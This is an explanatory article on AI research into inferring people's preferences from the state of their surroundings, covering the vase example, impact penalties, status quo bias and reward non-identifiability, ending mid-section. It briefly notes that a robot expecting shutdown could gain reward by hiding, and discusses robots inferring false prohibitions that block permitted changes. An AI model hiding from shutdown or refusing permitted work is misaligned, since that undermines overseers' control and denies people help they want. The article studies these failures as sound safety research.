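# Learning from the state of the world which changes to make and which to avoid

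## How the state of a room can show what people want

Learning preferences from the state of the world is an approach in artificial intelligence research in which a robot infers some of what people want from the condition of their surroundings. It applies where people have been acting for some time before the robot arrives, as in a furnished home. In the standard example, Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door across the room. A vase stands on the shortest path, and she forgets to tell the robot not to break it. A robot that assumes her instruction covers everything she wants will take the shortest path and break the vase. It may predict the breakage exactly, but nothing in her instruction tells it to avoid this.

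Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) used the example in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* to argue that the robot could see the missing information in the room, because Alice had been walking around there and the vase was still whole.

### What instructions leave out

An instruction usually names a change that somebody wants. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) describe chores as ways people want their house to differ from how it is now. Most of the many other things about the house should stay as they are, but people seldom mention them because they are so used to them. The idea first appeared in a 2018 workshop paper, *The Implicit Preference Information in an Initial State*, which calls the things a household robot should not do a "much larger space" than its task.

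Shah and Krasheninnikov ask the reader to try writing instructions for a robot waiter. Suppose it earns one point for each dish it serves, and more for serving sooner. Because it gains nothing by stopping to clean itself, it may track dirt and oil over the furniture. It may also knock over a cabinet of wine bottles in its hurry, or keep serving when the electricity fails. It may even split each dish into several smaller ones to collect more points. A robot that had learned only to leave the furniture alone would still split dishes, because that fault comes from how the task itself is described.

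McCarthy and Hayes (1969) described a related difficulty in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted a program that would choose its actions by logic, deducing from its premises that a plan would reach the goal. Suppose such a program has a premise that walking to the door puts it at the door. It cannot deduce from this that the vase will still be on the table afterwards, or that the walls will still be white, unless other premises cover those matters. The need to specify what stays the same as well as what changes is called the frame problem. Alice's robot has the problem in another form, because it can predict what will happen to the vase and lacks only the information that Alice minds.

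### The room in technical terms

A *state* is a full description of the room at one moment. For example, the robot is by the window, the vase is whole and the purple door is shut. An *action* is something the robot or Alice can do next, such as taking a step to the left. Doing nothing also counts as an action. The *dynamics* are the rules by which the state changes, both by itself and in response to actions. In Alice's room, stepping on the vase breaks it, no action mends it, and dust settles on it whatever anyone does. The *observed state* is the state the robot finds when it first looks, after Alice has been acting in the room.

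A *feature* is a measurable aspect of a state, for instance the number of broken vases or whether the robot is at the purple door. A *reward function* scores states by how much somebody wants them. Shah and colleagues use the simplest kind, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r(s) = \theta_1 f_1(s) + \theta_2 f_2(s) + \dots$$

Here the *f*s are the features of state *s* and the *θ*s are their weights. Alice's instruction amounts to a weight of, say, 1 on being at the purple door and 0 on everything else. This is the *specified reward*, the one the robot explicitly receives. Her real wishes might also include a weight of −5 on each broken vase. If the robot collects its reward at every step, and going around the vase takes two more steps, the shortcut earns two extra points under the specified reward. Under Alice's real wishes, the broken vase subtracts five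 points at every step from then on, so the longer route is better.

One established method the robot might use to find the missing weight is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and trains a system, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. IRL instead takes observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. If Alice takes two extra steps every morning to walk round the vase, a negative weight on broken vases explains her detour.

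People do not always do what suits them best, so the method must allow for error. The usual approach is to treat Alice as *noisily rational*, which means that she usually picks the better action, and does so more reliably when more is at stake. In the version Shah and colleagues use, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q}$, where *Q* is the total reward Alice can expect from that action onwards. If she has two actions with equal *Q*, she is equally likely to pick either. If their *Q* values differ by one point, she picks the better action about 73 per cent of the time, and if they differ by five points, more than 99 per cent. So she may cross the carpet on either side without much thought, but if she is fond of the vase, she will almost never walk through the vase.

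### A finished scene as evidence

IRL requires observing a person's behavior. Shah and colleagues proposed learning from the state of the room instead, because where people have been acting, "the state of the environment is already optimized for what humans want". They mean that a room's condition, even if imperfect, is partly the result of what people did for their own purposes, and so carries information about those purposes. For example, relatively few ways of repeatedly crossing a room would leave a fragile object in the middle of it intact. If the object is intact, Alice was probably taking care to avoid it. This inference compares how likely the object would be to survive with and without such care. The reward function that the robot works out from the observed state is called the *inferred reward*.

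In an interview with TalkRL, a podcast on reinforcement learning, Shah imagined a machine from elsewhere in the solar system that knows physics but has never met a human. On Earth it finds box-shaped structures with evenly spaced panes of glass and lights inside at night, and glasses of liquid that the slightest push would tip over. A random arrangement of atoms would not look like this. Given a hint that someone had arranged these things, the machine could begin to list what that someone wanted, and could conclude that it should not knock over the glasses.

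The state of a place can also show what people want done. A basket of apples beside an apple tree suggests that someone wants apples picked, since someone must have put the apples in the basket. But Shah and colleagues think the observed state is particularly useful for learning which side effects people care about. A *side effect* is a change that the robot causes but its task did not require. If people have already arranged a place to suit themselves, most changes will make it worse, which also explains the common intuition that a robot in doubt should do nothing.

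Looking at a room takes only a moment, much less time than watching its owner, and the room may hold the results of years of activity. But a robot that arrives late doesn't see which actions Alice took, and many different histories can end in the same room. It can reconstruct her actions only if it knows the dynamics, meaning how the room changes on its own and in response to what people do. Shah stressed in the interview that the inference about vases depends on the fact that a broken vase is very hard to put back together. If vases mended themselves overnight, a whole one in the morning would be no sign of care. By contrast, dust gathers under almost any reward function that Alice might have, so a dusty vase is no reason to think that she likes dust.

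The other alternative is to ask people, who can rate the robot's behaviour, compare two examples of it, or write down what they want. In his doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah objects that existing methods need a lot of expensive human feedback to learn even simple tasks. Questions also cover only what somebody thought to ask about, and nobody thought of the vase. But asking has an advantage when Alice wants something new, because she can say that she would like the sofa by the window, where it has never stood.

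The observed state also differs from a goal state, which a designer picks to show a robot what they want. For example, a designer might give the robot a photograph of a laid table to reproduce. Nobody picked the state of Alice's room on the day the robot arrived, so the robot has to separate what she wanted from what just happened.

### Charging the robot for every change

An *impact penalty* can protect the vase without the robot learning anything about Alice. It reduces the robot's reward when the robot changes the world, whether or not people want the change. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives a general form in which the robot receives its task reward minus $\beta \cdot d$, where *d* measures how far the present state departs from a baseline and *β* sets how heavily that departure counts.

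Their own measure, *relative reachability*, looks at which states the robot can still bring about. Let $R(x;y)$ be 1 if the robot can get from state *x* to state *y*, and 0 if it cannot. (A discounted version gives less credit the longer the journey takes.) The penalty for being in state *s* when the baseline is *s′* is the average loss of reachability over all states:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

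A room with ten floor squares and two vases, each either whole or broken, has forty possible states. The robot can reach all forty while both vases are whole. If it breaks one, it permanently loses access to the twenty states in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is 20/40, or 0.5. Breaking the other vase too raises the penalty to 0.75. A cruder rule, which checks only whether the robot can still return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for the first broken vase and adds nothing for any broken after it.

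The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, a robot with the relative reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would be irreversible. They also tested a robot that was rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it reached the end and broke. When the baseline was the world in which the robot had never acted, the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken in that world. Their remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that one step.

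In a later version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues expected the method of Shah and colleagues to interfere like the sushi robot, since it also relies on the starting state. The comparison is inexact because the method gives weight to a feature only if it helps explain how the state came about. A robot using it therefore has no particular reason to want the dish to stay where it is, as long as it knows that the belt moves by itself.

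*Attainable utility preservation*, the penalty that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose, measures the robot's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task. For an action *a* in state *s*, the penalty is

$$\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where $Q_i$ is the most that the robot could expect to collect under the *i*-th auxiliary reward function after taking the action, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The robot divides this sum by a scaling factor, multiplies it by a weight *λ* and subtracts it from its task reward. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary functions at random, and in their small simulated worlds as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Their explanation is that goals overlap: a broken vase gets in the way of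 every goal that involves vases, and the designer's true goal may well be among them.

The vertical bars in the formula make it penalize gains in ability as much as losses. This matters because a robot that expects its owner to switch it off could greatly increase its future rewards by hiding, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that gain.

Neither penalty depends on whether anybody wants the change. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. Making coffee affects the water and the coffee maker, so the robot may go out and buy a cup instead. The penalty counts the use of the water even though nobody minds it. Clearing a pile of boxes from a doorway makes many goals easier to reach, so attainable utility preservation penalises it even if Alice would be pleased. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it doesn't penalise clearing the doorway,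 but it does penalise throwing the boxes away if the robot can never get them back. Krakovna and colleagues concede that penalising all differences can impede desirable change more than penalising losses alone.

One defence of impact penalties is that the weight *β* can be set to allow the changes a task requires and discourage others. A large enough reward for an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, while the few seconds a robot saves by walking through a vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. This depends on setting the weight well. Turner and colleagues found that with their weight *λ* above 1, their robot never finished its task by reaching the goal, because finishing ended its chance to earn reward under every auxiliary function at once. No setting of the weight helps with a change that Alice would like but has not asked for. Such a change earns nothing under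 the specified reward, so the robot has no reason to make it even when the penalty is zero.

### Which changes would be welcome

An inferred reward can do better than a penalty here because it can, in principle, favour some changes and oppose others. In practice, it has what Shah's dissertation calls a "status quo bias". The method assumes that people have already arranged the state to their liking, so the inferred reward for that state is likely to be very high. If Alice's room is a mess, the robot will not infer from the mess that she would like it tidy.

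The host of TalkRL put a version of this to Shah, saying that there may be dirty dishes in the dining room and there is hunger in the world, but surely a robot should not conclude that people want either. Shah replied that a robot that could see the whole world would see trucks and cargo ships carrying food to people who want to eat it, and would infer that people care about food. He granted that if the robot assumed people were noisily rational, it might also infer that Western countries care only a little whether anyone else eats. He thought this was in some sense an accurate reading of what those countries do, but maybe not what people would want a robot to learn. His reply depends on the robot seeing evidence of effort, such as the ships and trucks, where people have worked on a problem without finishing. The robot has no such evidence about things Alice has never touched.

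Alice's room could be arranged in an enormous number of other ways. Each would require an *unmade change*, which is a possible change that Alice has not made, whether or not she would welcome it. Breaking the vase is one, and moving the sofa to the window may be another. A robot that only has to reach the purple door can avoid all unmade changes and do little harm. To improve the room, however, it must know which of them Alice would welcome, and it has only seen the room with none of them made.

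## Why an intact vase says more than a missing shelf

Suppose Alice's room has a vase in the middle of the floor and a bare wall where a shelf would fit. In all her time there, she has neither broken the vase nor put up a shelf. The robot can conclude that Alice probably wants the vase whole, but not that she would like a shelf, even if she would like one very much. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, explains the difference. The probabilities in the following examples are illustrative, not measured.

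### The vase

To apply the rule, the robot lists the possible explanations of what it sees. It multiplies each explanation's *prior*, which is how likely the explanation seemed beforehand, by how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. It then divides each result by the sum of the results.

Say the robot starts with a belief of 0.3 that Alice cares about the vase and 0.7 that she is indifferent to it. If she cares, she walks round it and it survives. If she is indifferent, she takes whatever path is convenient and has a 0.05 chance of breaking it at each step. She has been acting for 50 steps. An indifferent Alice leaves the vase whole only if she misses it fifty times in a row, which has a probability of $0.95^{50}$, or about 0.077. So the robot's new belief is

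$$P(\text{cares}\mid\text{whole})=\frac{0.3\times 1}{0.3\times 1+0.7\times 0.077}\approx 0.85$$

The result holds even if Alice is not perfectly careful. If she cares but still has a 0.002 chance of an accident at each step, the vase survives about 90 per cent of the time, and the robot's belief is 0.83.

Shah and Krasheninnikov's verbal version of this argument includes a third possibility, that Alice wants the vase broken. The intact vase nearly rules this out, because she would have broken it long ago. Indifference is harder to rule out, because the only evidence against it is that an indifferent Alice would probably have broken the vase by accident by now. This evidence is very weak if the vase stands in a corner where she seldom walks. With a 0.001 chance of breakage at each step, an indifferent Alice leaves the vase intact 95 per cent of the time, and the robot's belief that she cares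 rises only from 0.30 to 0.31. When Shah and colleagues simulated a room with a vase far from Alice's route, their robot broke it.

### The shelf

Now let the robot start with a belief of 0.3 that Alice wants a shelf. If she does not want one, the wall will be bare, since people hardly ever put up shelves by accident. If she does want one, the wall is bare only if something held her back. Call the probability of that *b*. Then

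$$P(\text{wants a shelf}\mid\text{no shelf})=\frac{0.3\,b}{0.3\,b+0.7}$$

If Alice nearly always does what she wants with her walls, *b* might be 0.05, and the robot's belief falls to 0.02. If putting up a shelf is enough trouble that *b* is 0.6, the belief falls to 0.20. If she could not have put up a shelf, *b* is 1 and the belief stays at 0.30, which is the highest it can be for any value of *b*.

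The bare wall is still strong evidence. A common measure of the strength of evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another. (The philosopher Elliott Sober uses it in his work on absent evidence, and notes that other measures would require other definitions.) The whole vase favours caring over indifference by 13 to 1. With *b* at 0.05, the bare wall counts against wanting a shelf by 20 to 1, so by this measure it is the stronger evidence. But the wall can only count against wanting a shelf, and a robot looking for improvements needs evidence that Alice would welcome something.

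The number 0.077 can appear in both calculations. Suppose an Alice who wants a shelf has a 0.05 chance of putting it up at each step. After 50 steps the chance that she still hasn't is $0.95^{50}$ again. In the vase calculation, 0.077 is the probability of what the robot sees if Alice is indifferent, so it strengthens the belief that she cares. In the shelf calculation, it is the probability of what the robot sees if she wants the change, so it weakens the belief that she does. As the time she has spent in the room grows, the two beliefs move apart:

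| Steps before the robot arrives | Belief that Alice cares about the vase | Belief that she wants a shelf |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.003 |

The *planning horizon*, or *T*, is the number of steps for which the robot assumes Alice has been acting. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, a robot that assumed too long a horizon still worked out what to avoid, but it became worse at inferring that Alice wanted apples picked, because she could have picked many more in the time it assumed she had.

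In the last column of the table, only delay can stop Alice. If some lasting obstacle stops her in 60 per cent of the cases where she wants a shelf, *b* never falls below 0.6, and the robot's belief that she wants one should never fall below 0.20. Over a long enough horizon, a robot that leaves lasting obstacles out of its model will become almost certain that Alice does not want things she has wanted for years.

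### Why a missing change cannot count in its own favour

The result for the shelf holds for any change, on one condition. Let *W* mean that Alice wants the change and *N* that nobody has made it. The condition is that wanting a change never makes a person less likely to have made it:

$$P(N\mid W)\le P(N\mid \text{not }W)$$

The overall probability $P(N)$ is a weighted average of these two, so it is at least as large as the smaller one, $P(N\mid W)$. By Bayes' rule,

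$$P(W\mid N)=P(W)\times\frac{P(N\mid W)}{P(N)}\le P(W)$$

The fraction is at most 1, so seeing that nobody has made the change cannot raise the robot's belief that Alice wants it. The belief stays the same if wanting the change would not have affected whether she made it, as when *b* is 1. Otherwise it falls, unless the robot was already certain.

Econlib, a website about economics, quotes a related proof by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Confidence in a claim before looking for a sign of it is a weighted average of the confidence after seeing the sign and the confidence after not seeing it. So if seeing the sign would raise confidence, not seeing it must lower confidence. Yudkowsky adds that the size of the drop depends on how reliably the cause produces the sign. Fossils rarely form, so a gap in the fossil record is weak evidence that a creature never existed. Similarly, a bare wall is weak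 evidence that a household doesn't want shelves if its members rarely get round to putting things up.

The proof doesn't show whether Alice would object to a shelf. "Not wanting" covers both indifference and dislike, and the bare wall isn't evidence for one over the other, because Alice wouldn't have put up a shelf in either case. If the robot starts with beliefs of 0.3 that she wants a shelf, 0.5 that she is indifferent and 0.2 that she would dislike it, and *b* is 0.05, these become 0.02, 0.70 and 0.28. Dislike has become more likely only because wanting a shelf has become less likely, and indifference is still two and a half times as likely as dislike.

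These figures can still change what the robot should do. If a shelf is worth one point to an Alice who wants it and minus one point to an Alice who dislikes it, then before looking at the wall the robot would expect to gain 0.1 of a point by putting one up unasked. After looking, it would expect to lose 0.26 if *b* is 0.05, lose about 0.02 if *b* is 0.6, and gain 0.1 as before if *b* is 1. So the right decision depends on how likely it is that something held Alice back, which the robot can't tell by looking at the room.

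The condition fails when wanting a change is a reason to put it off. Alice may be saving a bottle of champagne for her daughter's graduation. If she is, the bottle stays corked. If she isn't, she might open it on any evening, say with a 0.05 chance at each step. These are the same numbers as for the vase, so the corked bottle raises the robot's belief that she is saving it from 0.3 to 0.85. The robot has learned from an unmade change that Alice wants the change, but it doesn't know when, and opening the bottle today would be a bad mistake. High standards can have a similar effect, since someone set on finding the right sofa may go without one for longer than someone who would accept any sofa.

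### Kept, begun, maintained or never started

Much of what the robot sees results from Alice's actions, and the robot can learn from this in several ways. For example, the vase is still intact although Alice had many chances to damage it. If she really had those chances, this is good evidence for a prohibition, meaning a learned preference that something should not change. Shah and colleagues give a much larger-scale example where this inference fails. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, and it does, but in spite of human action. A method that explains the world by what people have done would not infer that they want to keep the oxygen.

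A robot can infer a positive goal, meaning a preference that something should change, from a task that Alice has partly done or keeps repeating. Suppose Alice leaves picked apples in the basket half the time if she wants apples picked, and one time in a hundred if she is indifferent. Finding apples there raises the probability that she wants them picked from 0.3 to 0.96. She may not want *more* apples picked, but the reward function assumes she does, because it counts every apple in the basket equally and so rates twenty above two. If Alice needed only two for a pie, a robot that follows the inferred reward will keep picking long after she has finished.

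Upkeep is easy to overlook because it leaves things looking unchanged. If the grass in a garden was short a year ago and is short today, a robot that knows how fast grass grows can work out that someone must have mowed it recently, and probably many times. The robot can therefore learn a positive goal, which is to keep mowing. Shah and Krasheninnikov make a similar point about clean floors. If people did not care about dirt on the floor, at some point they would have walked in with dirty shoes, and it would not be clean.

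A change that Alice has never begun leaves no trace. If she has wanted a shelf for years but never managed to get one, her room can be exactly the same as if she had never thought about shelves. A robot that has only the observed state must then reach the same conclusion in both cases. Better sensors or a more powerful algorithm would not help, because the room contains no difference to detect.

The robot's features affect which changes it treats as ones Alice has never begun. Suppose she has shelves on three walls. If the features include the total number of shelves, a fourth shelf looks like the next step in a task she has started. If each wall has its own feature, a shelf on the fourth wall looks like something she has never begun. A robot that counts the total might put up a shelf Alice would like, or it might cover a wall she has deliberately kept clear.

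Shah's dissertation concluded from a theoretical analysis that learning from a final state is "particularly well suited" to finding out which aspects of the state should not change. The vase and shelf calculations support this conclusion. The method can also learn positive goals from evidence such as baskets of apples and short grass.

### Why the room as it stands scores highest

The method of Shah and colleagues does not weigh up two or three explanations by hand. It is an algorithm called *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past* (RLSP), and it looks for the weights *θ* that make the observed state, $s_0$, as probable as possible. The probability of the observed state under given weights is a sum over everything that Alice might have done:

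$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{histories ending in }s_0}p(\text{history}\mid\theta)$$

If Alice could easily have rearranged the room to earn much more reward, she probably would have. A reward function that rates such an arrangement highly therefore gives the actual room a low probability, and RLSP moves away from that reward function. This creates the status quo bias, and Shah and colleagues expect the observed state to score highest. Since the robot starts in that state and can usually stay there by doing nothing, the inferred reward on its own tends to favour doing nothing. This bias comes from the model's assumptions, unlike the human bias of the same name.

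In a simplified example, Alice can tidy her room or leave it at each step, and once tidied, it stays tidy. As before, she picks the better of two actions one point apart about 73 per cent of the time. If she prefers the room tidy by one point, the chance that it is still messy after ten steps is about two in a million. If she is indifferent, she chooses at random each time, and the chance is about one in a thousand. If she prefers the mess by one point, the chance is about 4 per cent. So if the room is still messy after ten steps, the explanation that fits best is that Alice likes it that way.

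A stronger liking for mess would fit even better. Shah and colleagues limit this effect with a prior that makes very large weights implausible, but the prior cannot change the weight's sign to favour tidiness. The model does not allow for an Alice who wanted to tidy up and couldn't. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. They concede that it would be hard to infer how clean he would ideally like it.

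Timing can mislead the robot in the same way, because RLSP treats the moment the robot arrives as the end of Alice's plans. If it arrives the day before she moves house, it will find her belongings in boxes and may infer that she likes living that way, when she only packed them for the move.

The strength of the bias depends on what the reward function can refer to. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the algorithm could choose any reward function, it might simply give one point to the observed state and none to any other. This would fit the evidence very well but also rule out moving a teacup. Restricting the reward function to a few features prevents this. For example, a weight on broken vases protects the vase and leaves the robot free to move around. But the bias returns as the features become finer. With a separate feature for the position of every object, RLSP could infer a reward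 for keeping many of them exactly where they are.

The same paper describes how the algorithm can also explain a room without learning anything from it, by supposing that the room was already like this when Alice arrived and that she then did nothing. Knowing something about how the room used to look may be crucial to prevent this, though Lindner and colleagues did not run into the problem in their experiments.

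The bias has exceptions. If Alice has left apples in a basket, the inferred reward is higher for a fuller basket than for the one in front of the robot. For changes she has never begun, the robot usually needs another reason to act, such as an instruction. Even then, the instruction and the inferred reward conflict. Shah and Krasheninnikov expect that if Alice tells the robot to clean a messy room, the specified reward will favour cleaning and the inferred reward will not. Shah and colleagues think such conflicts are normal, since most instructions are to change something.

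### When absence looks like a prohibition

A robot with a poor model of the world can also mistake something that merely hasn't happened for something that must not happen. A robot that knows dust settles by itself learns nothing about Alice from a dusty vase, so its initial belief of 0.01 that she likes dust should not change. But if it wrongly thinks that dust appears only when somebody puts it there, it might estimate that the vase would be dusty 90 per cent of the time if Alice likes dust and only 1 per cent of the time if she is indifferent. Seeing a dusty vase then raises its belief that she likes dust from 0.01 to 0.48, and it may refuse to let anyone wipe the vase.

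Without any knowledge of dynamics, the robot could only look for patterns. It might notice that most vases are whole and sensibly decide to keep them that way. But most cliffs have no warning signs, and by the same rule the robot would stop people from putting one up. Whole vases and unmarked cliffs may be equally common, but many of the vases would have broken without care, while a cliff stays unmarked unless somebody brings a sign. The cliff would look the same whether people objected to signs or had never thought about them, so its appearance is no evidence of an objection.

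A robot that knows the dynamics can still make this mistake if it uses the noisily rational model, in which an indifferent person chooses at random among actions of equal value. If "put up a shelf" is one of twenty such actions, an indifferent Alice has a 0.05 chance of choosing it at each step, and the chance that the wall is still bare after 50 steps is only 7.7 per cent. If the robot began with a belief of 0.3 that she dislikes shelves and 0.7 that she is indifferent, the bare wall will make it 85 per cent sure that she dislikes them, so it treats the missing shelf as evidence of a preference, just as it does the intact vase. The error largely disappears if the robot models the job more realistically, as a long series of actions such as buying brackets and drilling holes. Even if the job takes only five actions, the chance of picking the right one from twenty every time is about three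 in ten million, so the robot would expect an indifferent person to leave the wall bare.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the same confusion in *inverse constraint learning*. In this problem, a robot watches an expert perform a task whose reward function it already knows, and must infer which constraint the expert was respecting, such as not breaking plates. The paper's method compares the expert with a learner that tries to maximize reward. If the learner gains reward from a move that the expert could have made but didn't, that move was probably forbidden. As with the vase, the inference is sound because the expert would have had a reason to make the move if there were no constraint. It gives no grounds for forbidding moves that would have gained the expert nothing.

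In practice, though, the method can forbid those moves too. Designers commonly add a bonus for varying actions, so the learner sometimes visits each state it can reach. The easiest way to separate its behaviour from the expert's is then to forbid every state the expert did not visit, including harmless ones. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which adopts the approach of Kim and colleagues, makes this step explicit by training a classifier to tell the states the learner visits from those the expert visits.

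Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by using several tasks that share one constraint. A person making a sandwich may never open the dishwasher, but a person clearing the table will, so the constraint cannot forbid opening it. Neither person breaks a plate, so breaking plates can stay forbidden. Comparing tasks removes some false prohibitions, but identifying the constraint exactly would take far more evidence. Their proof requires as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs, with each expert giving up some reward to respect the constraint. A room with forty states and five actions would need 200 policies. Kim and colleagues aim instead for a robot that is about as safe as the expert and does the task at least as well.

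Some researchers accept the false prohibitions for the sake of safety. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a "pessimistic" method that treats any behaviour outside the demonstrations as unsafe and lets the robot act only as a mixture of what it has seen. Kim and colleagues see an advantage in not needing to know the expert's reward, but they object that the method cannot generalise usefully and might do very badly at a new task. If no demonstration involved putting up a shelf, a robot that tracked shelves as a feature could not put one up even when Alice asked.

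## Reasons a person may not have made a change

In the shelf calculation, the robot's conclusion depended on *b*, the probability that something held Alice back if she wanted a shelf. That number covers many situations. She may have no drill, she may mean to put the shelf up in spring, or she may share the flat with someone who hates shelves. Even a robot that knew *b* exactly would not know what to do, because Alice could use help if she has no drill but would rather be left alone if she plans to put the shelf up in spring.

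The table sets out the main possibilities. "Inform" means telling Alice something she may not know and leaving the decision to her. Where the table suggests acting, the robot also needs some sign that Alice wants a shelf, because an obstacle can explain why she doesn't have one without showing that she wants one.

| Why there is no shelf | What the robot may find besides a bare wall | What would reveal the reason | What the robot should do |
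|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is indifferent | Nothing | She ignores a shelf that would cost her nothing | Refrain |
| She dislikes shelves | Filled screw holes | She has taken down or turned down shelves before | Refrain |
| She can't put one up | Books piled on the floor | She accepts help with similar jobs | Act |
| It is more trouble than it is worth to her | Books piled on the floor | She asks for one when a carpenter is there anyway | Act, if it is little trouble for the robot |
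| She doesn't know that it is possible or needed | Nothing | She changes her mind when she learns of it | Inform |
| She plans to do it later | Brackets in a cupboard | A date in her diary | Wait |
| She keeps putting it off | Dusty brackets in a cupboard | Several dates in her diary, all past | Inform, or offer to do it |
| She is attached to the room as it is | Nothing | She likes a shelf once she has lived with one | Inform, or offer a trial that is easy to undo |
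| Someone else objects | Nothing | The other person has taken a shelf down | Refrain until they agree |
| Nobody will do it alone | A shared hallway that everyone neglects | Each neighbour would pay a share | Inform all of them |

### What the reasons look like from outside

Whether Alice is indifferent to having a shelf on the wall or would dislike it, the robot should not put one up for her sake. The difference matters when the robot has another reason to change the wall. If a hook there would speed up its task, Alice would mind only if she keeps the wall clear on purpose.

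Shah's extreme example of inability is quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies. Nobody can affect them, so they would look the same whatever people wanted, and a robot can't learn anything about people's preferences from them. This does no harm as long as the robot knows that people can't affect quasars. If it thought people could move them, it would take every quasar's position as a sign that people approved of it.

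The atmosphere is a harder case, because people need its oxygen. Evolution adapted them to the air, so a robot that looks only for the results of human effort will miss this need. It may even conclude that people want more carbon dioxide, since their activity has been adding it.

A person may also not have made a change because they didn't know about the problem. Suppose a pipe behind Alice's kitchen wall has begun to drip and she hasn't noticed. Her inaction isn't evidence that she doesn't mind leaks, because she would have done nothing either way. Her other behaviour is better evidence. If she mops up every spill she sees, she would probably want to know about the pipe.

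A robot may act too soon when a person is partway through a plan. If it mistakes Alice's moving boxes for a settled arrangement, it might unpack them. On the TalkRL podcast, Shah mentioned an alternative, which is to treat the observed state as a moment picked at random from a life that goes on indefinitely, rather than as the end of her plans. A robot with that model could recognise the boxes as a temporary stage, provided it knew that people move house. Waiting a day would do very little harm, whereas Alice would have to spend her evening repacking if the robot unpacked the boxes.

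It is harder to infer what people want from the changes they haven't made when several people are involved, because RLSP assumes that exactly one person has been acting. Suppose five neighbours share a dark hallway. A light would cost £30 and be worth £10 to each of them. Together they would gain £20, but anyone who paid alone would lose £20, so the hallway stays dark. A robot that assumes there is a single resident will conclude that the light is worth less than £30 to that resident, when it is worth £50 to the five neighbours together.

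The same problem affects Shah's reply about world hunger, in which a robot sees how little Western governments spend on aid and infers that their countries care only a little about feeding people abroad. Effort also depends on how much difference people expect to make and whether they expect others to pay. A voter who cares a great deal, but thinks that one vote changes nothing or that the food will never arrive, may do as little as a voter who hardly cares. A robot that treats little effort as a sign of little concern will therefore underestimate how much people care about problems they find hard to solve or hard to coordinate on.

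### Wishes and errors that fit the same behaviour

If the robot could watch Alice for years, it might hope to work out which reason applied. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that even unlimited watching would not be enough by itself. In their set-up, the robot already knows the person's whole *policy*, meaning what they would do in every possible state, and it knows the dynamics too. It must split this policy *π* into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. A pair fits the person if

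$$p(R)=\pi$$

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The proof picks the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. So Alice's bare wall fits an Alice who doesn't want a shelf and acts sensibly. It also fits an Alice who wants one and always does the opposite of what she wants, and an Alice who wants nothing and acts from habit. Shah gave a simpler example in the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), a podcast interview. If he picks an apple over an orange, he may like apples, or he may like oranges and be extremely bad at getting them.

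Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that can produce an explanation. One absurd explanation gives a person one point for doing whatever they actually do, and adds a planner that always takes the next point. Its program is only a few lines longer than a description of the behaviour itself, so almost nothing can be shorter. A realistic explanation has to record much more, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

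The proof covers the absurd explanations and holds in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture, supported by evidence about the variety of human biases and of human judgements about them.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger, and she decides to match his bet. Her decision is consistent with two opposite wishes. She may want the money and trust the odds, which favour her, or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and trust his confident manner.

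People still manage to infer each other's wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake, which can't be learned from observation alone. Shah suggested to the Future of Life Institute that people use their own minds as a model, asking what they would have wanted if they had done the same thing. He also proposed that a robot could assume people are close to rational when an action's consequences are obvious. This assumption would help more with the vase than with the shelf, because walking into a vase has obvious consequences, while the benefits of a shelf are small and spread over years.

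Work from 2026 finds similar limits in less extreme models of choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brings together results that economists have been proving since 1993. In these models a person's behaviour depends on their rewards, on their beliefs about what their actions will do, and on how much they discount the future. How often they choose each action reveals only a difference in *Q*, the expected total reward:

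$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')$$

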